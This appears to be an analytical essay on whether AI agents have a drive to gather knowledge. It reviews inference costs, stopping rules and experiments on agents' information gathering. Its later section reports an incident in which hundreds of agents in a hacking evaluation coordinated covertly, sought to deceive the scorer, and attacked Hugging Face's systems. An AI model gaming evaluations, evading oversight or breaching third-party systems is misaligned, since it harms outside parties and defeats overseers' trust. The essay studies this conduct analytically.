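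Nor can the doubt keep halving if the system repeats the same check. If a faulty camera gives the same wrong total every time, another look through it is worth nothing. The system would have to weigh the paperclips, or build a second camera, or test its own memory, and it might learn some optics and metallurgy on the way. Still, it would learn them only for the sake of one number, and would have no reason to find out how many moons Jupiter has. Its inquiry is endless but concerns one narrow fact, whereas a drive to acquire knowledge would show itself across many goals and situations. (People whose land had become counting equipment would take little comfort from this.)

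### The falling price of machine reasoning

AI systems can do some kinds of inquiry with very little effort. A thousand copies of a program can read a thousand papers at the same time and share what they find. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI, the computing capacity that companies are building could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

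*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of running language models on tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics and repairs to real software, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year. The estimates are imprecise. The 90% confidence interval for the annual factor is 2.4 to 11.5 for science and 5.3 to 25.9 for mathematics. For software, the data are compatible with anything from a 32-fold annual fall to a rise of nearly half.

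If prices did fall tenfold a year, a check that now costs a thousandth of the paperclip goal's value would cost a millionth of it in three years. The system would then run nine checks instead of none, with no change in its goal.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Both trends can hold because better answers take more computation. In their illustration, the price of computation falls tenfold, but raising performance by 1% takes a hundred times as much computation, so the new record-setting run costs ten times as much as the last one. Questions at the limit of what models can do therefore become more expensive to answer, even as those that last year's best model could answer become cheap.

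Epoch AI's own estimate is higher. Luke Emberson and David Roodman estimate that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report on the study, OpenAI's o3 could answer about 81% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly for $0.30 a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004. The cost falls fastest when a level of performance is new, by an average of 66% a quarter at first and 32% two years later. Developers may have trained some models for such tests, and few users switch each time a cheaper model appears.

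In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tracked posted prices across the whole market and found a much slower fall. At constant quality, the price per token (the fragment of text by which companies measure use) fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, but did not fall after January 2026. The whole decline came from new and more capable models. For a customer who stayed with the same model, the price would typically have fallen by only about 7% a year. The data don't establish any decline in the price of a completed task, though they cover too few models to test Emberson and Roodman's result.

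An agent that can choose the cheapest adequate model for each check will get something closer to Emberson and Roodman's figure, while an agent tied to one supplier will get something closer to Zhu's. Individual prices can also drop suddenly. Willison (2026) reports in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in a single day.

Total spending can rise even as the price per check falls. When there is only one fact to establish, spending falls with the price, as the table shows. But if a tenfold price cut makes a hundred times as many questions worth asking, spending goes up tenfold. Something like this seems to be happening across the industry. Epoch AI's *Publications* page for November 2026 puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in one quarter and growing fourfold a year. That money pays for every use of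 the company's models as well as for training new ones, so the figure is weak evidence of how much any agent wants to know.

An agent responds to a cost only if it affects the agent's own goals. If training never penalised the agent for using tokens, it may treat them as free even though the customer pays for them.

### Knowledge that stays expensive

Even where thinking is cheap, the last few correct answers can be expensive. *Razavi-Bench* (2026) tests language models on 150 questions about analogue circuits. A score of about 88% costs less than $3 for the whole set and about 95% costs about $8, but the last 3.5 points to the top score cost another $20. Models can now reliably answer nearly two-thirds of the questions for about a cent each. But on questions that both older and newer models could answer fully, a full-credit answer now costs more, because answers have grown longer faster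 than token prices have fallen.

Even expensive thinking by a model may cost much less than paying a person to do the work. Redwood Research estimates that, on tasks the best models complete half the time, the models cost roughly 3% of what a person would, and that this share hasn't risen as the tasks have grown longer. If so, the bills are rising because models are doing bigger jobs. Companies will therefore probably keep paying for inquiry at the limit of what models can do, but the price is still well above zero.

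Physical work is slower. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) measures how AI models perform on robotics tasks, counting the time and money lost on failed attempts. The model with the highest score completed only 7.1 subtasks an hour, at $0.97 each. Two faster models completed 31.5 and 35.5 an hour, at $1.67 and $1.22 each. These prices cover the use of the model but not the robot. A dollar would buy only about one robotic subtask, compared with 2,500 answers to science questions at $0.0004 each. An agent would pay much more to count its paperclips by hand than to reread its records.

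Running more copies of an agent doesn't speed up the physical processes it has to wait for. A thousand copies can read a thousand papers as quickly as one copy can read one. With enough patients, they could also run a thousand five-year medical trials at once, but they would still wait five years for the results. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that the physical parts of scientific research will have advanced proportionally less by 2030 than the digital parts. It adds that this would create strong incentives to speed up the physical parts, so the gap may not last.

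Computing capacity is limited too. According to Epoch AI's November list, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while demand for AI chips continued to exceed supply. When a data centre is full, a copy that rechecks a settled result takes the place of one that could have done something useful, so an agent that values that other work loses something by running even a one-second check.

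So easy access to information doesn't make an agent equally keen on every kind of knowledge. We should expect it to read, calculate and recheck far more than it experiments, because experiments usually take more time and resources. If experiments became easier to run, it would run more of them.

### Making the checking stop

A designer could penalize the paperclip system for the time each check takes. The right penalty depends on how bad a mistake would be. If the penalty for a check is more than 0.0005 of the goal's value, the system won't check even once, which is fine for paperclips but not for a patient's dose of medicine. The system could also get around a penalty on hours by running a million copies that check at once. A deadline has a similar weakness. If the paperclips have to be ready by midnight, the system has no reason to check them afterward, but it might use every machine it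 can reach before then.

Penalizing the system for impact, meaning changes to the world beyond those the task requires, discourages it from building the machines. It could still recount its paperclips forever without disturbing anyone, which seems acceptable. But someone has to define impact in a form the system can calculate, and the system can be unsure about its impact as well as its count. If it is penalized as much for a large impact as for a wrong count, it has the same reason to keep checking that its impact was small.

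The designer could instead let the system stop once its confidence reaches a threshold. This is satisficing, and *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) calls the threshold the agent's aspiration level. If the paperclip system needs to be only 99.9999% sure, it will stop after ten checks even when checking is free.

The level has to be attainable, though. If there is one chance in 100,000 of a mistake that no available check can reveal, the system will never be 99.9999% sure and will keep looking for a better check. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* proves that one satisficing method loses only a limited total reward by not always taking the best option, but the proof requires the aspiration to be at an "optimal level". Setting it there takes some information about the rewards, which someone has to gather before the threshold can limit the system's investigation.

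A rule that accepts any good-enough plan would still allow a planet-wide counting network, since that would also make the system 99.9999% sure. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends to satisficing agents the kind of result that Turner and colleagues proved about shuffled rewards. If an agent picks at random among good-enough options, a position that offers more options will usually offer more good-enough ones, so the agent will tend to end up there.

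An agent can make extreme plans unlikely by quantilizing, which means picking at random from, say, the best 1% of a range of ordinary actions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. If one ordinary plan in a million is disastrous, choosing from the best 1% raises the chance of picking a disastrous one to at most one in 10,000. But a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep this rule when it improves itself or builds other agents. The paperclip system might pick an ordinary-looking plan to write a better counting program, and that program might not quantilize.

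People can also limit the checking from outside, for example with the effort settings that many language models now have, but these settings are crude. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) looks at software tasks that a model solved at every setting tested, including the lowest. For all five models, each increase in effort raised the average cost of these tasks. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, found that raising the model Kimi K3 from low to high effort increased its success rate from 69.7% to 78.4%. Raising it again to the maximum brought no measurable improvement, and 81% of the extra tokens went on tasks whose outcome didn't change.

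Some of the model's reasoning is useful and shouldn't be cut. When Zeng and colleagues deleted only the repetition and padding from its reasoning on software tasks, they removed 41% of the text and the model's success rate stayed at about 89%. When they deleted all the reasoning, the rate fell to 73%.

Excess is also hard to recognise one step at a time. When Zeng and colleagues cut agents off from the internet, the agents often kept retrying installations and looking for other ways to get what they could no longer reach. They produced much more text, but a smaller share of it counted as waste, because the model used to judge waste rated many of the retries as reasonable individually. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the software around the model should detect such obstacles, report them to the model, and end the run when further progress is unlikely. Someone then has to set the threshold,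 and a strict one will sometimes end a run that was about to succeed.

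## How much information language-model agents gather when it has a cost

An agent that wastes tokens may still gather too little information if it uses them on the wrong things. To judge whether it gathers too much or too little, we need to know how much it should have gathered. Researchers can often work this out in a controlled test, where they set the cost of each observation and the reward for a right answer. In these tests, language models have gathered both too much and too little information, and sometimes the same model has done both.

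### Boxes, questions and data files

In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave three tasks to Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The first is a simplified version of Weitzman's problem. One of three boxes contains a prize worth 1. The agent can guess a box, which ends the game, or look inside one first. Each look multiplies the prize by a discount factor.

According to Ding and colleagues, the best policy is to guess once the most likely box has a probability above the discount factor, and otherwise to look in that box. (The rule as they describe it isn't always optimal. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and a discount factor of 0.6, an agent that follows it looks first and earns 0.48 on average, but would earn 0.5 on average by guessing immediately.) The model played 100 games under each of four conditions.

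| What the model had | Games in which it matched the policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the probabilities nor step-by-step reasoning | 11% | 0.441 |
| Reasoning only | 23% | 0.476 |
| The probabilities only | 20% | 0.436 |
| Both | 94% | 0.625 |
| *The policy itself* | 100% | 0.649 |

The 23% understates how well the unaided model played. The policy uses probabilities that the model didn't have, and an agent that doesn't know them can only treat the boxes as equally likely, which will often lead it to a different move. The unaided model still collected 73% of the policy's reward. The 20% is better evidence of poor play, because the model had the probabilities in that case and didn't use them. In one game they were 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28, with a discount factor of 0.2. Guessing the second box immediately had an expected reward of 0.68. The model looked in the first box, then in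 the second, and then guessed the third, by which time discounting had reduced the prize to 0.04.

For the second task, Ding and colleagues used 1,000 factual questions, many of them obscure. The model could answer from memory or look up a passage first, and the discount factor for a look-up varied from 0.1 to 0.65. When the model always looked things up, it answered about 58% of the questions correctly. At a discount factor of 0.3, a look-up is therefore worth about 0.17 as much as a correct answer from memory, so the model should look up a question only if its chance of answering correctly from memory is below about 17%.

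Without step-by-step reasoning, the model looked things up for 97.7% of questions, and this rate barely changed with the penalty for a lookup. It got 62% of the answers right, more than any other version, but its average reward was 0.244, hardly better than the 0.226 it would have earned by never looking anything up. With reasoning, it looked things up for 61% of questions and earned 0.283. The size of the penalty still had little effect on how often it did so. It mostly answered directly when it could produce a plausible answer and looked the question up otherwise.

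Ding and colleagues then asked the model how confident it was in each answer and corrected these figures using its record on other questions. The correction reduced the average error in its stated confidence from about 62 percentage points to about 3. With the corrected figures in its prompt, the model's reward rose slightly, to 0.293. It looked things up for 65% of questions, slightly more than before, but did so more when the penalty for a look-up was small and less when it was large.

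The third task is closer to ordinary programming. The model has to read a data file without knowing three features of its format: which character separates the columns, which one marks quotations, and how many lines to skip at the top. The file's name offers clues, and the most likely value of each feature is right about two-thirds of the time. The model can test one feature at a time, or guess the format, write the code and see whether it works. Both reduce the reward. Depending on the version of the task, one run of the code reduces it as much as half a test, one test, two tests or four.

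An agent does well to run code on a guess when the penalty for a run is small, and to test first when one run is penalized as much as four tests. Qwen3-8B tested first every time, whatever the penalty. Ding and colleagues then trained it with reinforcement learning, using the reward discounted by these penalties. The average number of tests fell from 2.67 to 2.13 per task, but the trained model still never ran code before testing something. It adjusted to the penalty only when it also received estimates of the likely format. Training with these estimates raised its average reward from 0.259 to 0.268, but the advantage was statistically clear only where the penalty for a run was no larger than the penalty for a test.

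### When to question the user

Asking a person a question takes up their time and patience. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that decides whether to ask by estimating the value of the answer. A language model first assigns probabilities to the things the user might want. For each possible question, it then estimates how likely each answer is and how that answer would change the probabilities. The agent uses these estimates to calculate the question's value, then subtracts a fixed penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest net value, and acts once no question has a net value above zero.

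Dong and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks. In one, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals by asking yes-or-no questions, for a reward of 1. In another, it had to diagnose one of 15 diseases, for a reward of 10. The other two tasks were choosing a flight for a traveller whose tastes the agent could partly infer from past choices, and shopping online from a request that left out details such as size and colour.

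They compared the calculation with simpler methods, such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model reported a set level of confidence. They tried many settings of each simpler method and kept the best one for each task and price, whereas the calculation needed no tuning. The calculation matched or beat the best of these methods in 18 of 20 conditions. The more structured methods did better than an agent told only to ask when it needed to. The size of the reward also affected the calculation, as it should. In the medical task, the agent kept asking for several rounds after a rule based on confidence would have stopped.

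The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the animal and medical tasks combined.

| Cost of a question | Best simpler method | Its score | Score with the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Ask nothing | 0 | −0.96 |

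At the highest price, the agent would have done better to ask nothing. Dong and colleagues' method looks only one question ahead, but Hay and colleagues' proof about short-sighted agents suggests that this should make it stop too early. More likely, the models' probabilities were off and made the answers seem more valuable than they were. Dong and colleagues found that these probabilities were fairly accurate for animals but less accurate for diseases, where the rewards were ten times as large.

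### Searching for too long

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini, with and without a search tool. Half of the 1,188 questions had no answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. With search, the models answered 68.8% of the answerable questions correctly on average, up from 55.5% without it. But the share of unanswerable questions they rightly declined to answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%.

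Good's theorem covers only agents that condition correctly on what they find, so it doesn't rule out the second result. If a page of irrelevant text leads a model to guess, the model can do worse with free information than without it.

Xie and colleagues also raised o4-mini's search limit from 0 to 19. Its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving at about seven searches, while the cost of each correct response kept rising. Raising the model's reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled this cost, and its overall accuracy fell from 60.4% to 60.0%.

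In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice when a search tool stops helping. Each agent had eight actions in which to search for facts and answer a question. In some runs, the researchers replaced every search result with an unrelated paragraph. In others, the tool recovered after one to three failures, so an agent that gave up immediately would miss useful results.

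The agents whose judgements Zhang and colleagues recorded called the broken tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of the questions and kept searching on the rest. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered one of them. When the researchers made it answer, it got 114 right.

The original instructions didn't mention the limit on actions or that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so agents had some reason to keep searching. Zhang and colleagues therefore reran the test with this information in the prompt. The smaller models now answered, but mostly with their last action. When the limit rose from eight actions to 16, they waited until the sixteenth to answer. Waiting is harmless if searches carry no penalty, and it didn't reduce their success. But the smaller models still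 waited when each search carried a penalty of 0.05 and a right answer earned 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 overreacted to the same penalty and answered almost every question, regardless of what it had found.

Putting a stopping rule in the prompt only partly worked. Even when the researchers showed agents a running count of useless results and asked them to weigh continuing against answering, the count didn't determine when they stopped. A software limit was more reliable. After five useless results in a row, it allowed agents only to answer. Like Wald's rule, this limit made stopping depend on the accumulated evidence, and it raised the agents' success when the tool was broken.

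### Repeating the same measurement

An agent can gather too much of one kind of information and so get too little of another. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, simulated a laboratory in which an agent has 60 measurements to find the best of 160,000 protein variants. Each measurement includes some random error. The agent can measure a new variant or remeasure a promising one, and at the end it must choose one as the best.

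Nobody has worked out the optimal policy for this problem, so Karim and Keon compared five models with simple scripted rules. One rule tries small changes to the best variant so far and remeasures that variant a fixed number of times per round. Karim and Keon chose that number after the runs, which gave the rule an advantage. The models had no tools and worked only from the record of their past measurements. The first two columns come from an artificial set of variants and the last two from real data on the protein GB1, with the names scrambled so that no model could answer from memory. The best possible pick scores 8.76 in both datasets.

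| | Share of repeats, artificial data | Final pick | Share of repeats, GB1 | Final pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| *Scripted rule* | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

On the artificial data, models that repeated 14% and 94% of their measurements chose almost equally good variants. The models that repeated most of their measurements rarely chose a variant because of one lucky reading, but they tried so few variants that they missed the best ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro tried many variants and then often chose one that it had measured only once. On GB1, one reading per variant is usually enough to rank the best ones correctly, so repeats have little value. DeepSeek V3.1 tried an average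 of 2.4 different variants per campaign on that dataset.

The three heavy repeaters still repeated at least half of their measurements when Karim and Keon removed the random error, although a second reading could then add nothing to the first. Giving the models a running summary of past readings changed the share of repeats by at most five percentage points, so they hadn't simply lost track. Explaining to them how the variants' scores arose did no better. But giving them a list of ten untried variants reduced the share sharply. Most variants don't work at all, and the laboratory rejects orders for them, so the models seem to have repeated old measurements because they couldn't think of new variants that the laboratory would accept. With the list, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 improved their picks on GB1 by more than three units.

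### Stopping too soon

Other agents commit to a choice after very little evidence. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent delegated a task in each of 50 rounds to one of two other agents, one of which was better. In most of the 30 runs, it settled on one within the first few rounds and hardly ever tried the other again. It often settled on the worse one, whereas a standard bandit rule that adds a bonus for less-tried options usually found the better one. Early commitment isn't always a mistake, though, since even a Bayes-optimal agent sometimes abandons the better option.

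Older models had the same weakness. Karim and Keon cite a 2024 study in which Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave bandit problems to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Only GPT-4 explored well, and only when it reasoned step by step and had a summary of its past choices.

Several agents also stopped searching early in *You Know What I Mean* (2026), a test of finding the item that someone refers to in conversation. They made no further progress after a few tool calls, often without coming across the right item. Gemini 3 Flash kept searching and had found 75% of the items by its tenth step.

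All these agents had a task to complete. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave agents no task and told them to explore freely and gather as much useful information as they could. The agents had up to 100 steps in simulated households, science laboratories and crafting games. Ye and colleagues had listed the places, objects and possible actions in each environment, and counted how many of them each agent discovered.

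Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5% of them on average and GPT-4.1 found 49.3%, while the three small open models found between 22% and 31%. The small models often repeated themselves or stopped with many steps left. Reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks made this worse. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B found 12.6% instead of 22.2% and stopped after about nine steps.

Ye and colleagues then gave each explorer's notes to another small model carrying out tasks in the same environments. Notes from Claude Opus 4.5 raised the second model's success rate by 8.6 percentage points, while notes from the small models lowered it by one or two points. This is another case in which free information did harm because the agent that received it used it badly.

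### Why the errors go both ways

Ding and colleagues mainly blame poor calibration, meaning a mismatch between a model's confidence and its actual chance of being right. Their box-opening results support this explanation, since a reasoning model did almost perfectly once it had the correct probabilities. Their results on factual questions support it less. Qwen3-8B answered only 23% of those correctly from memory, so a typical error of 62 points in its confidence must have been mostly overconfidence. An overconfident agent should look things up too rarely, but Qwen3-8B looked up nearly everything when it didn't use step-by-step reasoning.

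Poor calibration doesn't fully explain what Zhang and colleagues saw. Their agents judged the search results accurately. The researchers also asked the agents to estimate their chances of success if they kept searching and if they answered immediately. Answering was the better choice at 595 points by Llama-3.1-8B's own estimates, but it answered at only 32 of them. Some models overestimated the value of continuing and others underestimated it, yet nearly all kept searching.

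Habits from training fit these cases better. In *SAAS* (2026), researchers trained a model to answer questions with a search tool and rewarded it only for the final answer. The model soon searched by default, and the rate of needless further searches rose to about 50%. Ye and colleagues found the opposite, although both groups used reinforcement learning with a reward for success. The results probably differ because a search often leads to a right answer, and this model had no penalty for searching, whereas looking around a simulated house seldom helps a model finish a chore it has practised many times. When Ye and colleagues rewarded exploration itself in one training run out of six, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded at 70.9% of its tasks, compared with 68.4% after training on tasks alone.

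Agents may also search too much because they don't know the cost, but telling them has had mixed results. Ding and colleagues stated the cost of a look-up in their prompts, which had almost no effect on the model without step-by-step reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues stated a cost, the behaviour of Claude Haiku 4.5 changed far too much and that of the smaller models hardly changed. Including a cost in the training reward had a clearer effect, reducing the number of tests that Qwen3-8B ran by a fifth.

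In many of these experiments, the agent had most of the information it needed but failed to base its decision on it. *AlgoWorlds* (2026) describes the same failure in planning problems where agents could make up to 255 requests for information. They generally collected enough to identify the best plan, but even the top model, Claude Opus 4.8, found it in only 39% of cases. Of the methods covered in this section, the best made the decision explicit by having a reasoning model or a program compare the probabilities with the price. This evidence suggests that habit explains most of the behaviour of agents that don't make this comparison, and that calibration matters more for agents that do.

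### Whether newer models do better

The tests with the clearest optimal policies used small or older models. Ding and colleagues tested only Qwen3-8B, and Dong and colleagues used two models from 2025. The stronger models of 2026 have mostly been tested against looser standards, where they do better overall, but unevenly.

Of the agents Zhang and colleagues tested, only Claude Sonnet 5 became somewhat more likely, without prompting, to answer as useless results accumulated. It still used all its actions on 45% of the questions where the five-result rule would have stopped it. In Karim and Keon's laboratory, GPT-6.1 Sol came closest to a sensible balance, and its average pick on GB1 was slightly better than the scripted rule's, though the difference may be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes produced more than 16,000 tokens of reasoning before a single round, yet in 78% of its campaigns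 on the artificial data it picked a winner it had measured only once.

Claude Opus 4.7's information gathering depended a lot on the task. In one version of *You Know What I Mean*, working inside Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, it averaged only 0.25 unnecessary tool calls. In the simulated laboratory, where it had no tools, 75% of its measurements were repeats.

Two strong models can also respond very differently to the same offer of free information. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), agents predicted the results of AI training runs. Adding a search tool raised the average cost per question from $0.17 to $0.58 for Claude Opus 5, but only from $0.08 to $0.13 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers did not calculate how much searching would have been best.

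### What a short task can reveal about a drive

The models that searched excessively often didn't seek information eagerly in other situations, as they should have if a drive to acquire knowledge explained their searching. Qwen3-32B usually searched a broken tool until it ran out of actions when reasoning was switched off, answering from memory on only 11% of the questions. Switching reasoning on raised that share to 97%, and the model often answered before seeing any real result, even when the tool was about to recover. In the simulated laboratory, the models that repeated experiments heavily passed up new variants, which would have taught them far more. The small models in Ye and colleagues' test stopped exploring while they still had free steps left, even though they had been instructed to learn all they could.

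This evidence counts against a strong, general drive to acquire knowledge in the models tested, most of which are small. It is much weaker evidence about agents that work for weeks. The tasks allowed at most a few hundred actions, and often only eight, and someone else had chosen the question. The agent usually had nothing further to do once it had answered, so it lacked a far-sighted agent's main reason to learn more than the question required, which is that the knowledge could improve later decisions.

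The prices were also mostly hypothetical. If a prompt states that each search costs 0.05, an agent that searches anyway may not have given up anything it values, and may just have failed to follow an instruction. The price is more meaningful for the models that Ding and colleagues trained on the discounted reward, because it helped determine which behaviour the training reinforced. Those models ran fewer tests after this training than before it.

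The free exploration in *Look Before You Leap* comes closest to testing for a drive to acquire knowledge, because the agents had no task in which to use the information. But the researchers had asked them to explore, and there was no penalty for taking steps. The 89.5% that Claude Opus 4.5 discovered therefore measures how well it can explore on request.

A better test would give an agent a long task that it had learned to value completing, then offer it information that was irrelevant to the task and that it could gather only by lowering its chance of success. The researchers would repeat this with many different tasks, tools and reductions in the chance of success. An agent that valued information only as a means would decline every time, so one that kept gathering it would have a drive in the sense used here, even if the drive were only a searching habit left over from its training.

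## Cases where AI agents gathered information nobody had asked for

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability at OpenAI, about 700 AI agents helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to, and most of them were looking for information. They continued for days, and some sacrificed their own chances in the test so they could learn more. Neither behavior could occur in the controlled tests with priced information.

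The fullest account of their behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. The three could not read everything, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise the material. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models behind the attack, and METR warns that its analysis probably contains errors nobody caught.

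### Which decision the information served

Each agent had a task from ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must use one specified flaw in a program to obtain a "flag". The flag is a piece of data that proves the agent got in. Some tasks are impossible because the specified flaw doesn't give the required access. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to pass. They found a way to leave messages for one another, and soon had a shortcut that produced the flag for any task. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says in a summary with the same title that this took the agents four hours.

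An agent could then have submitted the flag and passed. But a paper about ExploitGym had led the agents to expect that the scorer would examine the record of their actions and fail any agent that had got the flag the wrong way. They didn't know that OpenAI had set up no such check, so they spent the following days trying to find out how the scorer worked and how to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face partly because they hoped to find records of other test runs there.

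The agents could therefore use the information to decide what to submit. If an agent gave its flag a 10% chance of being accepted, learning how to make acceptance certain would be worth 0.9 of a pass. But the flag would have been accepted anyway, so an agent that was going to submit it had nothing to gain. These agents greatly overvalued evidence because of a mistaken belief, whereas the mistaken belief in the Go/Stay example made an agent undervalue it. They were in much the same position as Bostrom's paperclip system, which has its million paperclips but keeps investigating whether they will count.

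METR had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
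| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of them, the main reason was to understand or reach the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or records. In its technical report, OpenAI emphasizes solutions, saying that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Fortune (2026) had earlier described the attack the same way. METR's reading seems better, because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. Either way, what the agents sought was relevant to whether they would pass.

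Even the research that looked most like curiosity had a practical purpose. When some agents' computing environments restarted without warning, other agents collected reports, argued about the cause and built automatic monitoring to test their theories. They aimed to use the restarts to make their tasks solvable or to hide what they had done.

The label "opportunistic exploration" fits this account least well. METR found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something interesting to share. An employee of Hugging Face similarly told Fortune that the agent was mapping out what it could do. Another agent gave "intellectual value" as one reason for work that wouldn't help with its own task. But at least 41 of the 44 explorers also wanted information about the scorer, since only three agents in the sample did not. As Yudkowsky and Soares argue,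 an agent can have good instrumental reasons to look around without knowing what it will find, and an agent with an impossible task has few better options.

### What the agents gave up

From the perspective of many agents, the search was nearly free. An agent that couldn't complete its task lost little by investigating something else, and OpenAI had given some agents far more computing time than its customers can use. Many also believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the flag too early.

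Some agents made much larger sacrifices. Certain experiments on the scorer could crash an agent or ruin its task, and others gave a result only after the agent had submitted its answer and shut down, so only other agents could use the result. Organisers recruited volunteers for these experiments, mostly agents that had almost used up their computing budgets. One volunteer still had a very large budget and worried about throwing away its chance, but it agreed after other agents pressed it to go ahead, reasoning that its utility was "maybe already near zero".

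Another agent prepared an experiment, then cancelled it minutes before submitting its answer. It roughly estimated that the experiment could help in fewer than 5% of cases, while the risk to its task might be above 20%. The agent weighed the value of the information against the risk of gathering it, and cancelled the experiment because the risk seemed greater.

An agent that cared only about its own score would not have volunteered for an experiment whose result it would never see, but one that also cared about other agents' scores might have. Suppose an agent gives itself a 5% chance of passing and thinks its experiment would raise the chances of 200 others by one percentage point each. By volunteering, it gives up 0.05 expected passes for itself and adds two for the others. Health economists value medical research in the same way, multiplying the benefit per patient by the number of patients.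 So the sacrifices are evidence that the agents wanted to help one another or gave in to pressure, but they can be explained without assuming that the agents wanted knowledge for its own sake.

The attack harmed Hugging Face most, and the agents gave this harm little weight. Many wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, but METR found that ethical concerns only rarely changed what they did. They did forgo information in one case, when an agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access but dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as manipulation of a real person.

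### Whether the search stopped

An agent with a drive to acquire knowledge would keep spending effort on it after its choice was settled. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks in its version of the test (22%) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This suggests that agents went looking for information when they were stuck and seldom otherwise.

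However, an agent that solves its task submits the answer and shuts down, so it also has less time to find the board. OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to take part. The comparison can't show what a successful agent would have done with an extra day.

The agent that organised much of the research hoped Hugging Face's systems might control the programs the agents had to break into. It had other agents look for a connection, and when they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. An agent that values information only as a means should behave this way. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.

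Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 that the analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that an outside process ended them. The next day, Hugging Face shut out the rest. We therefore don't know whether the agents would have stopped searching once they were sure of passing.

### Agents with nothing to do

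An agent with no task has no pending decision of the usual kind, so anything it investigates is its own choice. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) set up such agents with six models from 2025. Each agent had a writable memory and could message a human operator, who could reply but not start a conversation. It could not use the internet or run programs. After each response, the software restarted it with its own notes. Szeider ran each model three times, for ten cycles each time.

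The 18 runs fell into three patterns. In seven, the agent gave itself a project and worked through it. One run of OpenAI's o3 began by collecting ideas about ant colonies, then invented an algorithm based on them, wrote a program to test it, and looked for mistakes in the program, which it could not run. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. A Gemini 2.5 Pro agent predicted what its first action in the next cycle would be, got it wrong, and planned a better experiment. In the other seven, the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature. GPT-5 and o3 always chose projects, and Claude Opus 4.1 always chose philosophy.

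This behavior may not reflect a general appetite for knowledge, because the instructions told each agent that it was "designed for continuous exploration" and had to choose what to explore. Exploring was therefore close to being the task, as it was for the agents in *Look Before You Leap*. Omohundro predicted that AI systems would study themselves, as these agents did, but his reason was that self-knowledge helps a system improve itself, and these agents couldn't change how they worked.

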